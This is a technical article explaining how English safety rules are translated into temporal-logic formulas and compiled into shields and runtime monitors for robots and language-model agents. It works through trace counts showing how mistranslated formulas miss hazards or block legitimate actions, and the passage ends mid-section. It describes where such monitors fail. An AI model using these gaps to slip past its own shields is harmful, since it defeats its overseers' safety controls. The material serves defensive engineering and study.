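# Safety shields and runtime monitors built from mistranslated safety rules

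## How an English safety rule becomes a shield or a monitor

A shield is a program that blocks or replaces an agent's actions so that the agent's behaviour never violates a given formula. The agent may be a robot, a traffic-light controller or a language model that issues commands. A runtime monitor only watches the agent as it runs and reports whether its behaviour violates the formula. Engineers use these programs when they cannot prove the agent itself safe, as is normally the case with trained neural networks. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 250 agents on a simple navigation task and examined the five best. None of the five hit anything in 100 random trials, but for each one a formal check found inputs on which it could steer into a wall.

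The formula behind a shield or monitor usually starts as a safety rule written in English. A translator (today usually a language model) turns the rule into logic, and software compiles the logic into the shield or monitor. The intended rule is what the people who wrote the English sentence wanted to permit and forbid, and the compiler has no access to it.

A cleaning robot in an office building might have the rule "never enter the room before the alarm is off." This rule is short enough to trace through every step from English to a shield or monitor.

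### From the sentence to a formula

Translation starts with picking out atomic propositions, basic statements that are true or false at each step of a run. This example uses *enter*, which is true at a step when the robot crosses the threshold, and *off*, which is true at a step when the alarm is off. Each proposition needs a binding, the link to the events or sensor readings that make it true. *Enter* might be bound to a door sensor or to the robot's own estimate of its position, and *off* could be bound to a message from the alarm panel. A binding can be wrong even when the formula is correct. Once the propositions are bound, a run becomes a trace, a sequence of steps that records which propositions are true at each.

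In 1977, Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for specifying which traces are allowed, to check programs. It adds operators about time to the ordinary "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (Ulus, 2026) defines the future and past operators side by side, and its definitions are used below. A dot marks a step at which neither proposition is true, and each trace is complete as shown.

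| Operator | Holds at a step if | Trace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| G p, "always" | p holds at this step and every later one | off, off, ·, off | G off fails at step 1 because of step 3 |
| F p, "eventually" | p holds at this step or a later one | ·, ·, off, · | F off holds at steps 1 to 3 and fails at step 4 |
| X p, "next" | a next step exists and p holds there | ·, off, ·, · | X off holds at step 1 only |
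| p U q, strong until | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that | ·, ·, off, off and enter | ¬enter U off holds at step 1 |
| p W q, weak until | p U q holds, or p holds from this step on | ·, ·, ·, · | ¬enter W off holds at step 1, but ¬enter U off fails |
| Y p, "previously" | a preceding step exists and p held there | ·, off, ·, · | Y off holds at step 3 only |
| O p, "once" | p holds now or held at an earlier step | ·, off, ·, enter | O off holds at steps 2 to 4 |
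| p S q, "since" | q holds now or held earlier, and p has held at every step after that | ·, off and enter, off, off, · | off S enter holds at steps 2 to 4 and fails at step 5 |

Notation varies a little. Ulus writes P for "once", *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026) uses O, and the monitoring tool described in *Reelay* (2026) accepts the plain word. A larger difference is whether traces end. Pnueli's logic uses infinite traces because a controller has no natural last step, but many applications, including the teaching game in *Tempus fugit* (2026), use finite ones. On a finite trace, X p is false at the last step whatever p is, and a strong until holds only if its q occurs before the trace ends.

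The room rule can now be written as ¬enter W off, which forbids entry until the alarm is off, and forbids it forever if the alarm stays armed. A translator who prefers past operators would write G(enter → O off), which means that at every entry the alarm is off or has been off before. The two formulas allow the same traces, since both forbid only entries before the first *off*.

Other formulas look just as natural. ¬enter U off forbids the same early entry but also requires that somebody eventually switch the alarm off, so a robot that waits outside an armed room all night breaks the rule. G(enter → off) requires the alarm to be off at the moment of every entry. If a guard switches the alarm back on at midnight, this formula forbids the robot to enter, whereas the weak until, ¬enter W off, still allows it because the alarm was off once. The English sentence does not settle which formula its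 writer intended. A translator who picks the wrong one produces a mistranslation, a well-formed formula that allows a different set of traces from the intended rule. A mistranslation may permit hazards, block legitimate work, or do both.

### From the formula to a monitor

A weak until unfolds one step at a time:

¬enter W off = off ∨ (¬enter ∧ X(¬enter W off))

This equation is nearly a program. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, analyse the technique behind it, called formula progression. After each observed step, the monitor rewrites the formula into what the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. The formula for the room rule simplifies to "true" if *off* is true at that step, and to "false" if *enter* is true and *off* is not. Otherwise it stays the same. Treating these three results as states gives an automaton, a small machine whose state can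 change with each step it reads. It stays in its initial state until the alarm is off or the robot enters, then moves to the "true" or "false" state and remains there.

Bigger formulas give bigger automata. *Ain't No Stopping Us Monitoring Now* (2022) reports that the resources needed to build a monitor grow exponentially, though running the finished monitor takes only linear time. Ulus points out that past operators are simple to monitor because their truth depends only on what the monitor has already observed.

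The three states correspond to three verdicts defined by Amjad and colleagues. A monitor returns "satisfied" if every infinite continuation of the observed steps satisfies the formula, "violated" if no continuation does, and "not yet known" otherwise. Once it returns "satisfied" or "violated", later steps cannot change the verdict. The room monitor returns "not yet known" twice and then "satisfied" on the trace ·, ·, off. It returns "not yet known" and then "violated" on the trace ·, enter.

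Because that verdict is final, the monitor for the room rule ¬enter W off has nothing left to check once the alarm has been off for a single step. If the guard then rearms the alarm and the robot enters, the verdict remains "satisfied". A monitor for G(enter → off) would flag that entry, but it could never return "satisfied", because the next step could always violate the rule. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) gives "always a" as the simplest case of a monitor without a "satisfied" state. For formulas of this kind, the best verdict an operator can get while the system runs is "not yet known".

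### Safety and liveness

Whether a monitor can ever report a violation depends on the kind of property. A safety property is one for which every violating trace has a finite prefix that proves the violation, whatever follows. "No entry before the alarm is off" is a safety property because an early entry proves the violation. A liveness property is one that no finite prefix can refute, because some continuation always satisfies it. "The robot eventually cleans the room" is a liveness property because the robot may still clean the room later.

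Some formulas cannot be usefully monitored because no finite run settles whether they hold. Amjad and colleagues give the example of G(request → F acknowledged), the standard requirement that every request is eventually acknowledged. After any finite run, what follows could contain only requests, which would violate the formula, or only acknowledgements, which would satisfy it. A monitor for this formula would therefore consume power without ever reporting anything but "not yet known".

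Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. The strong until ¬enter U off, for example, is equivalent to (¬enter W off) ∧ F off, where the weak until is the safety property and F off is the liveness property. A monitor can detect a violation of the weak until but never of F off, because the alarm might still be off at some later time. Engineers often avoid this problem by setting a deadline. As Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) note in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, "every request must be answered within five time units" is a safety property, because a finite trace can show that the time has run out. An English rule that demands an answer "eventually" does not specify a deadline, so the number has to come from another source.

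A monitor can sometimes reach a verdict earlier if it has a model of the system. *Predictive Varanus* (2026) evaluates the three verdicts over only the continuations that the model allows. Suppose that in the model an alarm takes ten steps to disarm and a robot can no longer stop before the door. Every continuation then ends in a forbidden entry, so the monitor can report the violation before it happens. However, the verdict now depends on the model as well as the formula.

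### From the formula to a shield

A shield must act before a violation occurs, so it needs some way to look ahead. The idea of a shield comes from hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) proposed attaching a small, trustworthy circuit to a large design that nobody could fully verify. Their example is a traffic-light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never have green together, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have a phase of red before green passes from one road to the other. Earlier enforcement methods halted the program, suppressed or inserted actions, or buffered them until they proved harmless. These methods don't suit a traffic light, which must always show a signal. Bloem and colleagues therefore required the shield to correct the output immediately, guarantee the stated properties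 (correctness), and otherwise change it as little as possible (minimum interference).

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, extended the method to agents that learn by trial and error. They build the shield from the automaton for the formula and an abstraction of the environment, a simplified model of how the world may respond to each action. The shield needs this model to plan ahead. A car that must not go over a cliff has to brake long before the edge, and the formula "never over the edge" doesn't specify braking distances.

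In a model of this kind, the cleaning robot moves along a corridor one cell per step, and after a stop command it rolls one more cell before standing still. The alarm may be off at any step, or may stay armed forever. A synthesis program treats the run as a game between the environment and the agent. At every step, the environment picks whatever the model leaves open, here the state of the alarm, and the agent picks an action. The agent loses if the automaton reaches its "violated" state. The program treats the environment as hostile in order to find actions that are safe whatever happens.

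Each state of the game combines a state of the model with a state of the automaton. The program first marks the states in which the robot has already broken the rule. Then it works backwards and marks every state from which, whatever the agent does, the environment has a response that leads to a marked state. For example, a robot rolling one cell from the door of an armed room will enter whether it is told to drive on or to stop. The alarm may still be armed when it enters, so the program marks this state too. Two cells from the door, driving on leads to a marked state, but stopping leaves the robot at rest one cell short of the door. The state two cells away therefore stays unmarked, and the shield will permit only the stop command there.

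When a pass through the game marks no new states, the unmarked states form the winning region, the states from which the agent can keep satisfying the formula forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits exactly the actions that are certain to keep the agent in this region. The robot may therefore brake for no visible reason, for example in an empty corridor two cells short of a door.

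In the worked example of Alshiekh and colleagues, a 100-litre hot-water tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and its inlet valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second when the valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litres a second. The game has 602 states. The resulting shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six litres while nothing drains. This limit is not written in the formula but follows from the formula and the model together, so an error in either would change it.

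A shield can take one of two places in the control loop. A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, acts before the agent chooses and offers it only the safe actions. The agent must be able to accept such a list, as some learning algorithms can. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, acts after the agent chooses, passing the action on if it is safe and substituting a safe one otherwise. It works even with an already trained agent that has no information about the shield. Both designs use the same winning region, so they enforce the same formula.

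Current practice often replaces the strict division between safe and unsafe with a degree of risk. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present TempestPy, a Python library that builds shields for standard learning software. The user supplies a model, a safety property in a probabilistic relative of LTL, and a threshold. Their sample code sets a threshold of 0.05 on the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. For every action in every state, the library computes the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. A pre-shield offers the actions at or below the threshold. If there are none, it offers the least risky ones, so the agent always has an action available.

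This guarantee is weaker than the original one, and also weaker than the threshold suggests, because the limit applies to each decision separately. Könighofer and colleagues describe a small example in which an agent takes the tolerated risk at every step and exceeds the limit over the whole run. Setting the threshold to zero and modelling the environment as hostile restores the absolute guarantee. In both cases, the user of TempestPy must normally also write a function that turns the agent's observations into states of the model. That function is a set of bindings written in a few lines of Python.

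### What the guarantee covers

For a shield of the absolute kind, the guarantee is a theorem, and its exact form matters. Let φ be the formula, M the model of the environment, and f the function that carries out the bindings by turning states of the world into truth values. Then:

*Every trace that the shield permits satisfies φ, provided that the environment behaves as M allows, where f decides which propositions are true at each step.*

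The proof by Alshiekh and colleagues is conditional in this way. They show that the automaton for the formula can reach its error state only after the model has reached its own, which happens when something happens in the world that the model excludes. The game treats such a departure as a win for the agent, because the shield has to work only in environments that fit the model. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge a limit in the bindings too. They write that a shield can keep an agent out of every state labelled "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. A monitor guarantees only that its verdict is right about φ on the trace that f produces, and this guarantee needs no model unless the monitor predicts.

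Rodríguez and Sánchez (2026), in *SafeTap*, show how strong the theorem is within those terms. They placed a shield around a simulated four-legged robot that receives its commands through a language model. In 480 scenarios where a human gave the orders, the robot committed 495 safety violations without the shield and none with it, even when the commands were nonsensical. They describe the combined behaviour as correct "with respect to the specification". One of their English rules disables jumping when the battery is low. The corresponding formula requires the jump bit to be 0 whenever a battery reading on a scale from 0 to 15 is below 2. The shield will always enforce that formula, but the proof does not address whether "low" should mean below 2 or below 5.

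The room rule, "never enter the room before the alarm is off", is likewise absent from the theorem, which mentions φ, M and f. Somebody could change the rule in the project's documentation to "never enter the room while the alarm is on", which forbids the midnight entry that ¬enter W off allows. The compiler would still produce the same shield, and the proof would still be valid.

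## What a wrong formula lets through and what it blocks

A shield built from a mistranslated formula enforces that formula exactly, so it errs where the formula and the intended rule allow different traces. A missed hazard occurs when the formula allows a harmful trace that the rule forbids, so the shield or monitor treats it as compliant. A false block occurs when the formula forbids a trace that the rule allows, so the shield stops a legitimate action or the monitor flags it.

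A formula is too permissive if it allows every trace the intended rule allows and some that the rule forbids, so its only errors are missed hazards. It is too strict if it forbids every trace the rule forbids and some that the rule allows, so its only errors are false blocks. A formula that allows some forbidden traces and forbids some allowed ones is incomparable with the rule and produces both kinds of error. At the extremes, an unsatisfiable formula allows no trace, and a vacuous rule is satisfied only because its triggering condition is never met.

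Enforcement theory covers both kinds of error, but it measures them against the formula. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, call a monitor sound if the actions it outputs always obey the property, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of runs that already obey it. Bloem and colleagues set similar requirements for a shield, which they call correctness and minimum interference. A monitor can be sound and transparent for a formula that misses most of the hazards, because "the property" in both definitions is the formula.

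### Four steps and 81 traces

Suppose a coding agent works on a folder in runs of four steps. Each step is an edit (e), a backup of the whole folder (b) or the deletion of a file (d), so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible traces. The owner's rule is "delete only if a backup was made since the last edit", and the correct formula is

G(d → (¬e S b)).

A backup must come before every deletion, with no edits in between. The folder already contains files when the run starts, so the owner wants a backup before the first deletion even if the agent has edited nothing. Deleting a file does not make the backup out of date, so one backup can cover several deletions.

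We can count the allowed traces by tracking whether each run is "covered", meaning that it has a backup with no later edit. Every run starts uncovered. A backup makes any run covered, and an edit makes any run uncovered. A deletion leaves a covered run covered but breaks the rule in an uncovered run. Each covered run therefore has two covered continuations and one uncovered continuation, while each uncovered run has one of each. After one step, there is 1 covered run and 1 uncovered run. The counts are 3 and 2 after two steps, 8 and 5 after three, and 21 and 13 after four. The rule therefore allows 34 of the 81 four-step traces and forbids the other 47.

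The table compares this formula with six errors, judging each on complete runs.

| What the shield or monitor enforces | Traces allowed | Missed hazards | False blocks | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(d → (¬e S b)), the intended rule | 34 | 0 | 0 | correct |
| G(d → O b), a backup at any earlier time | 41 | 7 | 0 | too permissive |
| G(d → Y b), a backup in the step just before | 29 | 0 | 5 | too strict |
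| ¬d U b, no deletion until a backup | 40 | 7 | 1 | incomparable |
| G(d → F b), a backup after the deletion | 41 | 19 | 12 | incomparable |
| The correct formula, but no event counts as d | 81 | 47 | 0 | vacuous |
| G(Y b), the condition "if the agent deletes" left out | 0 | 0 | 34 | unsatisfiable |

G(d → O b) leaves out "since the last edit". It allows only edits before the first backup and anything afterwards. If the first backup comes at step 1, the other three steps can be anything, which gives 27 traces. A first backup at step 2, 3 or 4 adds 9, 3 or 1 more, and the trace eeee, with no backup and no deletion, brings the total to 41. The seven missed hazards are bede, bedb, bedd, beed, bbed, bded and ebed. In each, the agent backs up, edits, and then deletes without backing up again.

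G(d → Y b) allows a deletion only in the step directly after a backup. It therefore forbids five harmless sequences, bddd, bdde, bddb, bbdd and ebdd, in which the agent deletes two or more files after one backup. A translator might write this formula after reading "since the last edit" as "immediately before".

The formula ¬d U b uses a strong until, which requires the backup to happen. It misses the same seven hazards as G(d → O b) and also rejects eeee, a run in which the agent never deletes anything and so needs no backup. With a weak until, it would allow the same 41 traces as G(d → O b).

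The formula G(d → F b) reverses the order and requires a backup after every deletion. Reversing each trace turns this into "every deletion needs an earlier backup", so the formula again allows 41 traces, though not the same ones. It rejects a legitimate trace whenever no backup follows the last deletion. Such a trace has a covered beginning, then a deletion, then only edits. There are 8 covered beginnings of three steps, 3 of two steps and 1 of one step, so the formula blocks 12 legitimate traces. It allows the other 22, along with 19 harmful ones such as edeb, where the agent deletes without a backup and only backs up what is left at the end. G(d → O b) allows the same number of traces, but the reversed formula makes more than four times as many errors.

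### What each class does to a shield and a monitor

When a monitor's formula is too permissive, every alarm it raises is justified, because any trace that breaks the formula also breaks the intended rule. But the absence of an alarm does not guarantee that a trace follows the rule. The monitor for G(d → O b), for example, raises no alarm for seven hazards. A shield built from the same formula blocks only behavior that should be blocked, but it lets those seven runs through unchanged.

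If a formula is too strict, every complete run its monitor accepts obeys the owner's rule, but a run that triggers an alarm may obey it too. For example, the monitor for G(d → Y b) raises an alarm when the agent deletes two files after one backup, which the owner's rule allows. A shield built from the same formula blocks the second deletion and, if it is a post-shield, substitutes another action. With an incomparable formula, neither an alarm nor its absence shows whether the agent obeyed the rule.

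An unsatisfiable formula is as strict as a formula can be. G(Y b) requires a backup in the step before every step, which is impossible at step 1 because no step comes before it. A monitor can return "violated" before the agent has done anything. A shield that must always supply an action has no allowed action to supply. A monitor that can halt the agent does so before step 1, which leaves an empty run. Even halting fails if the property also counts the empty run as a violation. Ligatti and colleagues proved that the property violated by every run, including the empty one, is the only computable safety property that no sound monitor can enforce.

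Vacuity is different because it concerns why a rule holds, and it can occur whether a formula allows too much or too little. If no event counts as a deletion, the condition d in G(d → (¬e S b)) is never true and all 81 traces pass. Now suppose a translator writes G(d → b), leaving out any reference to earlier steps. The agent performs only one action per step, so a step cannot be both a deletion and a backup, and the formula forbids every deletion. It allows only the 2⁴ = 16 traces made of edits and backups, producing 18 false blocks. The rule holds on those 16 traces only because the agent deletes nothing.

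One rule can also make another one's condition unreachable. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, translated 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine into logic and checked them with a solver, a program that decides whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. One requirement applied when venous pressure fell below its lower limit. Another required the pressure to stay at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. As long as the second holds, the first never applies. Hall and Eiers treat such a finding as a reason for an engineer to review the requirements, because the stronger one may be a mistake. The overlap may also be deliberate, because the pressure in a real blood line can fall despite the requirement.

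The numbers in the table are counts of traces, not probabilities of harm, because an agent does not choose its four actions at random. An agent that makes a backup when it starts work, and then edits and deletes all day, will produce a harmful trace that G(d → O b) allows in almost every session, even though only 7 of the 41 four-step traces the formula allows are harmful. The proportions also change with the length of the run. With ten steps, G(d → O b) allows 29,525 traces and the correct formula allows 10,946, so 63 per cent of what the wrong formula allows is harmful, compared with 17 per cent for four steps. The counts also don't measure how serious an error is. One missed deletion may destroy a month's work, while a false block may require one extra backup.

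### What happens to "eventually"

The verdicts in the table are for complete runs, but a shield or monitor works during the run. This makes little difference for safety properties, since a finite trace is enough to prove any violation. *VIGIL* (2026) uses this fact in its monitor for language-model agents. An agent's run is a finite sequence of tool calls, and a safety rule applied to a recorded finite trace unfolds into a plain logical formula that a solver can decide.

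A monitor may be unable to fully enforce a formula that contains "eventually". A cautious monitor blocks an action only when no continuation could still satisfy the formula. It therefore enforces only the formula's safety part, which Amjad and colleagues call the safety closure. This is the set of infinite traces whose finite prefixes can all be extended to satisfy the formula, and it is the smallest safety property that contains the formula. The safety part of a safety property is the property itself, while that of a liveness property is the set of all traces, which leaves the monitor nothing to enforce.

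The reversed rule G(d → F b) is a liveness property, since a backup may still follow any deletion. A monitor that waits for proof of a violation therefore blocks nothing, so all 47 harmful traces pass and the 12 false blocks disappear. A shield built by the usual method also lets the harmful traces pass, because Alshiekh and colleagues compute theirs from "the safety part of the given system specification".

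Reducing the strong until ¬d U b to its safety part, ¬d W b, removes only the requirement that b eventually happens. The weaker formula allows eeee, so the monitor no longer makes its one false block, but it still misses the same seven hazards.

Other systems enforce the requirement by preventing the run from ending until the agent has met it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) gives the example of an agent in a security operations centre whose policy requires that an incident ticket exist at all steps and that the agent resolve or escalate it "before you finish". The end of the run provides a deadline, which the word "eventually" does not. This works well for a ticket, because the agent can still escalate it late in the run. It fails for the reversed backup rule, because the agent can delete anything as long as it makes a backup before it finishes, and by then the unsaved work is gone. Of the 47 harmful runs,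 19 end normally and 28 cannot end until the agent makes a useless backup. The same delay applies to the 12 legitimate runs that the formula rejects.

A monitor's verdicts can also depend on where the run ends. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, lets verdicts depend on a model of the system. If the model includes the fact that every run stops after four steps, the monitor for G(d → F b) can report a violation at step four, whereas without that fact it can never report one.

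Two other ways to enforce such a formula give very different results on the reversed rule. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that can only allow an action or halt the program. He pointed out that a program may stop at any moment, so such a monitor must prohibit every prefix that would break the policy if the run ended there. Under G(d → F b), a run that ends right after a deletion breaks the formula. A halting monitor that guarantees the formula must therefore stop the agent before its first deletion, which leaves only the 16 traces without deletions. This blocks every harmful deletion but also interrupts 18 legitimate runs.

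Ligatti and colleagues analysed a more flexible monitor, the edit automaton, which can hold actions back. It lets the program continue as if an action had been accepted, waits until the sequence so far satisfies the property, and then releases everything it has held. Under the reversed rule, it holds each deletion until the agent makes a backup and then carries out both in the original order. If no backup follows, the deletion never happens. Many harmful deletions still get through, because a later backup releases them. The method also has a practical limit. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor cannot simulate sending an email if the program then waits for the reply.

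The following table shows the same wrong formula, G(d → F b), applied in these four ways, assuming that the agent attempts the same four actions whatever the monitor does.

| How the system enforces G(d → F b) | Harmful runs in which an unprotected deletion happens (of 47) | Legitimate runs it interferes with (of 34) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks only on proof of a violation | 47 | 0 |
| Refuses to let the run end before a backup | 47 | 12 |
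| Holds deletions back until a backup arrives | 26 | 12 |
| Halts at any prefix that breaks the formula | 0 | 18 |

The effect of a wrong formula therefore also depends on how the system handles unfinished obligations. An engineer who learns that the order in a rule is reversed needs to know how it does so before concluding that the error is dangerous, annoying, or both.

### Where in the formula the error lies

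Most safety rules require an excusing condition to hold whenever a trigger occurs. In the backup rule, the trigger is a deletion and the excusing condition is a backup with no edit after it. The same error has opposite effects in these two parts. Broadening the trigger makes the rule stricter because it applies more often, whereas broadening the excusing condition makes it more permissive because the agent can satisfy it in more ways.

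The effect occurs if the formula G(d → (¬e S b)) is correct but only one of its three terms matches the wrong events.

| Term | Error | Traces allowed | Missed hazards | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | Edits also count as deletions | 8 | 0 | 26 |
| d | Nothing counts as a deletion | 81 | 47 | 0 |
| b | Edits also count as backups | 54 | 20 | 0 |
| b | Nothing counts as a backup | 16 | 0 | 18 |
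| e | Deletions also count as edits | 16 | 0 | 18 |
| e | Nothing counts as an edit | 41 | 7 | 0 |

Ordinary mistakes about what counts as an edit or a backup can change which traces the correct formula allows. Edits might count as backups if the editor saves a copy automatically and somebody treats that copy as a backup. The formula then rejects only the 27 traces that begin with a deletion. Deletions might count as edits if the program that watches the folder reports every change in the same way. Each deletion then cancels the backup that should have permitted it, so the agent can never delete anything. If nothing counts as an edit, the condition ¬e S b reduces to O b, and the correct formula allows the same 41 traces as the mistranslation G(d → O b).

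Broadening the term e makes the rule stricter, even though e belongs to the excusing condition, because e has a negation in front of it. Whether an error makes a formula stricter or more permissive depends on how many negations apply to the mistranslated term. The left side of an arrow counts as one negation, because p → q means ¬p ∨ q. The operators "always", "eventually", "until" and "since" do not affect the count. Broadening a term makes the formula more permissive if the count is even, as for b, and stricter if it is odd, as for d and e. Narrowing a term has the opposite effect.

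Numbers in a formula follow the same pattern. Hall and Eiers give the requirement that an alarm must activate if a bolus (a single large dose of fluid) is active and the infused volume exceeds 400 millilitres. Both conditions form the trigger, so a translator who leaves out the bolus broadens it and gets extra alarms. One who writes 500 instead of 400 narrows it, and the alarm may not sound at 450 millilitres. If the rule instead required the volume to stay below 400 millilitres, writing 500 would also make it too permissive. Adding the bolus condition would weaken that rule, because it would then apply only while a bolus is active.

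This method has limits. If a mistranslated term leaves out some events it should cover and includes some it shouldn't, for instance because the monitor watches backups of a different folder, the wrong formula and the correct one are usually incomparable, meaning that each allows some behavior the other blocks. The same is usually true when a mistranslated term occurs under an even number of negations in one place and an odd number in another, as happens in rules with "exactly when".

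Amjad and colleagues show that the safety closure is monotone, which means that if one formula allows everything another allows, its safety part also allows everything the other's safety part allows. So if a formula is too permissive, a monitor that waits for proof of a violation will not be too strict. If a formula is a too-strict version of a safety rule, its monitor will not let through any trace that the rule forbids, although it may lose some or all of the extra strictness.

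### Rules joined with "and"

Real specifications contain many rules, and a shield has to satisfy all of them. Bloem and colleagues define the traces allowed by a specification as those allowed by every one of its properties. Schneider notes that halting monitors used in tandem likewise enforce all of their policies, so engineers can split a complicated policy into simple ones.

When rules are combined by intersection, a formula that is too permissive removes only the protection its own rule was meant to provide. If the backup rule mistakenly allows all 81 traces, a separate rule against sending files outside the company still works, and it may catch some of the runs that the backup rule misses. But if one of a hundred rules is an unsatisfiable formula such as G(Y b), their conjunction allows no trace, even if the other ninety-nine are perfect.

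Two rules can also conflict with each other, even if an agent can satisfy each one alone. G(d → b) forbids all deletions but still allows 16 traces. Suppose the specification also contains F d, which translates a rule that the agent must delete an expired record at some point in the run. F d alone allows 65 traces, but no trace satisfies both formulas.

A strict rule can also hide the errors of a permissive one. If a specification contains both G(d → O b) and the stricter G(d → Y b), it allows only the 29 traces that the stricter formula allows, and no hazard gets through. If users then complain that they cannot delete two files in a row, an engineer may remove the strict rule. The false blocks stop, but the unchanged G(d → O b) now lets through seven hazards that the strict rule had blocked.

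### When a strict formula leaves no safe move

A formula can allow many traces and still be impossible for a shield to enforce. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes satisfiable formulas from realizable ones. A formula is satisfiable if at least one possible course of events satisfies it, and realizable if the agent can satisfy it whatever the environment does. A shield needs a realizable formula because it does not control the environment.

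A rule that only forbids an action is usually realizable, since the agent can leave the action out. The backup rule is of this kind. An agent that only edits can never break it. Difficulties begin when another rule requires the action. Suppose the environment can signal that the disk is full, and a second rule requires the agent to delete a file in the next step whenever this happens:

G(full → X d).

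With the correct backup rule, the agent can always comply if it sees the signal before choosing its action for that step. It makes a backup when the signal first appears and deletes in the next step. If the disk is still full, it keeps deleting, and the same backup covers every deletion.

With the stricter G(d → Y b), the environment wins in three steps. It signals "full" at steps 1 and 2, which forces deletions at steps 2 and 3. The deletion at step 3 needs a backup at step 2, but the agent had to delete at step 2, whatever it did at step 1. This formula had only five false blocks when judged on its own, but together with a reasonable second rule it makes the specification unrealizable, so the synthesis program cannot produce a shield.

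Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025) report in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* that specifications for shields are often unrealizable, and they search for short explanations of why. In their introductory example, the environment chooses a whole number x at each step and the agent chooses a whole number y. If x is below 2, the next y must be greater than 1. If x is 2 or more, y must be smaller than x in the same step. The agent can easily follow either rule alone. But if the environment plays 1 and then 2, the agent needs a whole number greater than 1 and smaller than 2. In other specifications, the environment's winning moves depend on what the agent has done, which makes the conflict harder to see from the rules.

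A stricter formula shrinks the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever, before it makes synthesis fail. In the hot-water tank example of Alshiekh and colleagues, the valve must hold each setting for three seconds, so the shield bars opening it above 93 litres, six below the highest safe level of 99. The shield also bars closing it below 4 litres, because three litres may drain before the valve can open again.

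If the translator assumes ten time steps per second and requires thirty steps, but the model uses one-second steps, the valve must keep its setting for thirty seconds. At two litres a second, up to 60 litres can flow in during that time, so the shield blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 39 litres. Up to 30 litres can drain away, so the shield blocks closing the valve when the tank holds less than 31. The agent can still run the tank, but with far less freedom over when to switch the valve. If the valve had to keep its setting for fifty seconds, 100 litres could flow in and overflow a 100-litre tank from any starting level, so opening the valve would never be safe. If the valve were already open, the agent would eventually have to close it to prevent an overflow and could not safely reopen it before the tank ran dry, so there would be no winning region.

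The synthesis program detects such a failure before anyone uses the shield. But some shields are built without full synthesis and look for a safe action only when they need one, so they can run out of safe actions during operation. Kim and colleagues measured this with a simulated robot navigating around unknown obstacles. One rule prohibited collisions. Another prohibited the robot from repeating an action in the same position within a certain number of recent steps, to keep it from going in circles. The shield compared actions by sorting them into cells on a grid. With the coarsest grid and a memory of one step, the shield found no permitted action at some point in 31 of 500 test runs. This rose to 288 runs with a memory of 13 steps and 336 with 100. A longer memory makes the rule stricter, and when the grid treats nearly all actions as the same, the robot soon uses them up.

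A finer grid eliminated the problem in the tests but not always in the specification. With the finest grid and a memory of 100 steps, all 500 runs went without incident, yet a formal check showed that there were still situations in which no action was permitted.

Synthesis can also fail because of requirements on the shield. The original method of Bloem and colleagues lets the shield depart from the agent's choices for at most k steps in a row after a violation. According to *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), this limit is impossible to meet for many safety-critical systems, because nobody can guarantee that a finite number of corrections will be enough. An "unrealizable" result therefore does not prove that the safety rule was mistranslated.

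Even when a safe action always exists, the agent may get little done. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, the rule against collisions barely reduced the performance of fully trained agents. One reached its goal in 87 per cent of runs with or without the shield. They also tested an agent without its distance sensor. Unshielded, it crashed in 78 per cent of runs and reached its goal in 22 per cent. With the collision rule it never crashed and reached its goal in 40 per cent, but in the remaining runs it moved back and forth until time ran out. Adding the rule against repetition, which forbids more traces, raised its success rate to 47 per cent.

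## How translations go wrong, how often and in which direction

The kind of mistake a translator tends to make determines whether an engineer should expect missed hazards or false blocks, and an accuracy score does not show which to expect. In the studies that sorted mistakes by kind, both people and language models most often left out part of the rule, which usually makes the formula too permissive.

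### People who write formulas by hand

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) were the first to study how people misunderstand LTL. Two of them had attended a talk where a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL, and nobody else in the partly expert audience noticed. Their study had four rounds over two years. In the first, 90 students in a university logic course wrote translation questions for one another, and the software prioritised the questions that produced the most disagreement. The team put a selection of these confusing sentences to 57 students the following year and then to 29 researchers, all of whom knew some LTL and 22 of whom worked in formal methods, the mathematical specification and checking of software. In the last round, 11 students reasoned aloud as they answered, which helped the team distinguish slips from misconceptions.

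Most of the questions concerned a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. Participants translated English into LTL, translated LTL into English, and judged whether a given trace satisfied a formula. They found writing formulas hardest. The students in the second round got 47 per cent of their formulas and 23 per cent of their English translations wrong, while the researchers in the third got 28 and 15 per cent wrong. The students who reasoned aloud did about as badly as the earlier class, with error rates of 47 and 24 per cent. The sentences were short and the participants had no solver to help them, so these rates may not apply to engineers at work.

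Two of the researchers then sorted the wrong answers using a code book of eleven labels, which they revised over eight practice rounds. In a final test on 28 formulas, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.91, where 1 is perfect. The table shows the six most common errors in writing formulas and how many answers in the last three rounds received each label. An answer can have several labels. Each row includes an example of the error in a safety rule, and the last column gives the effect in that example.

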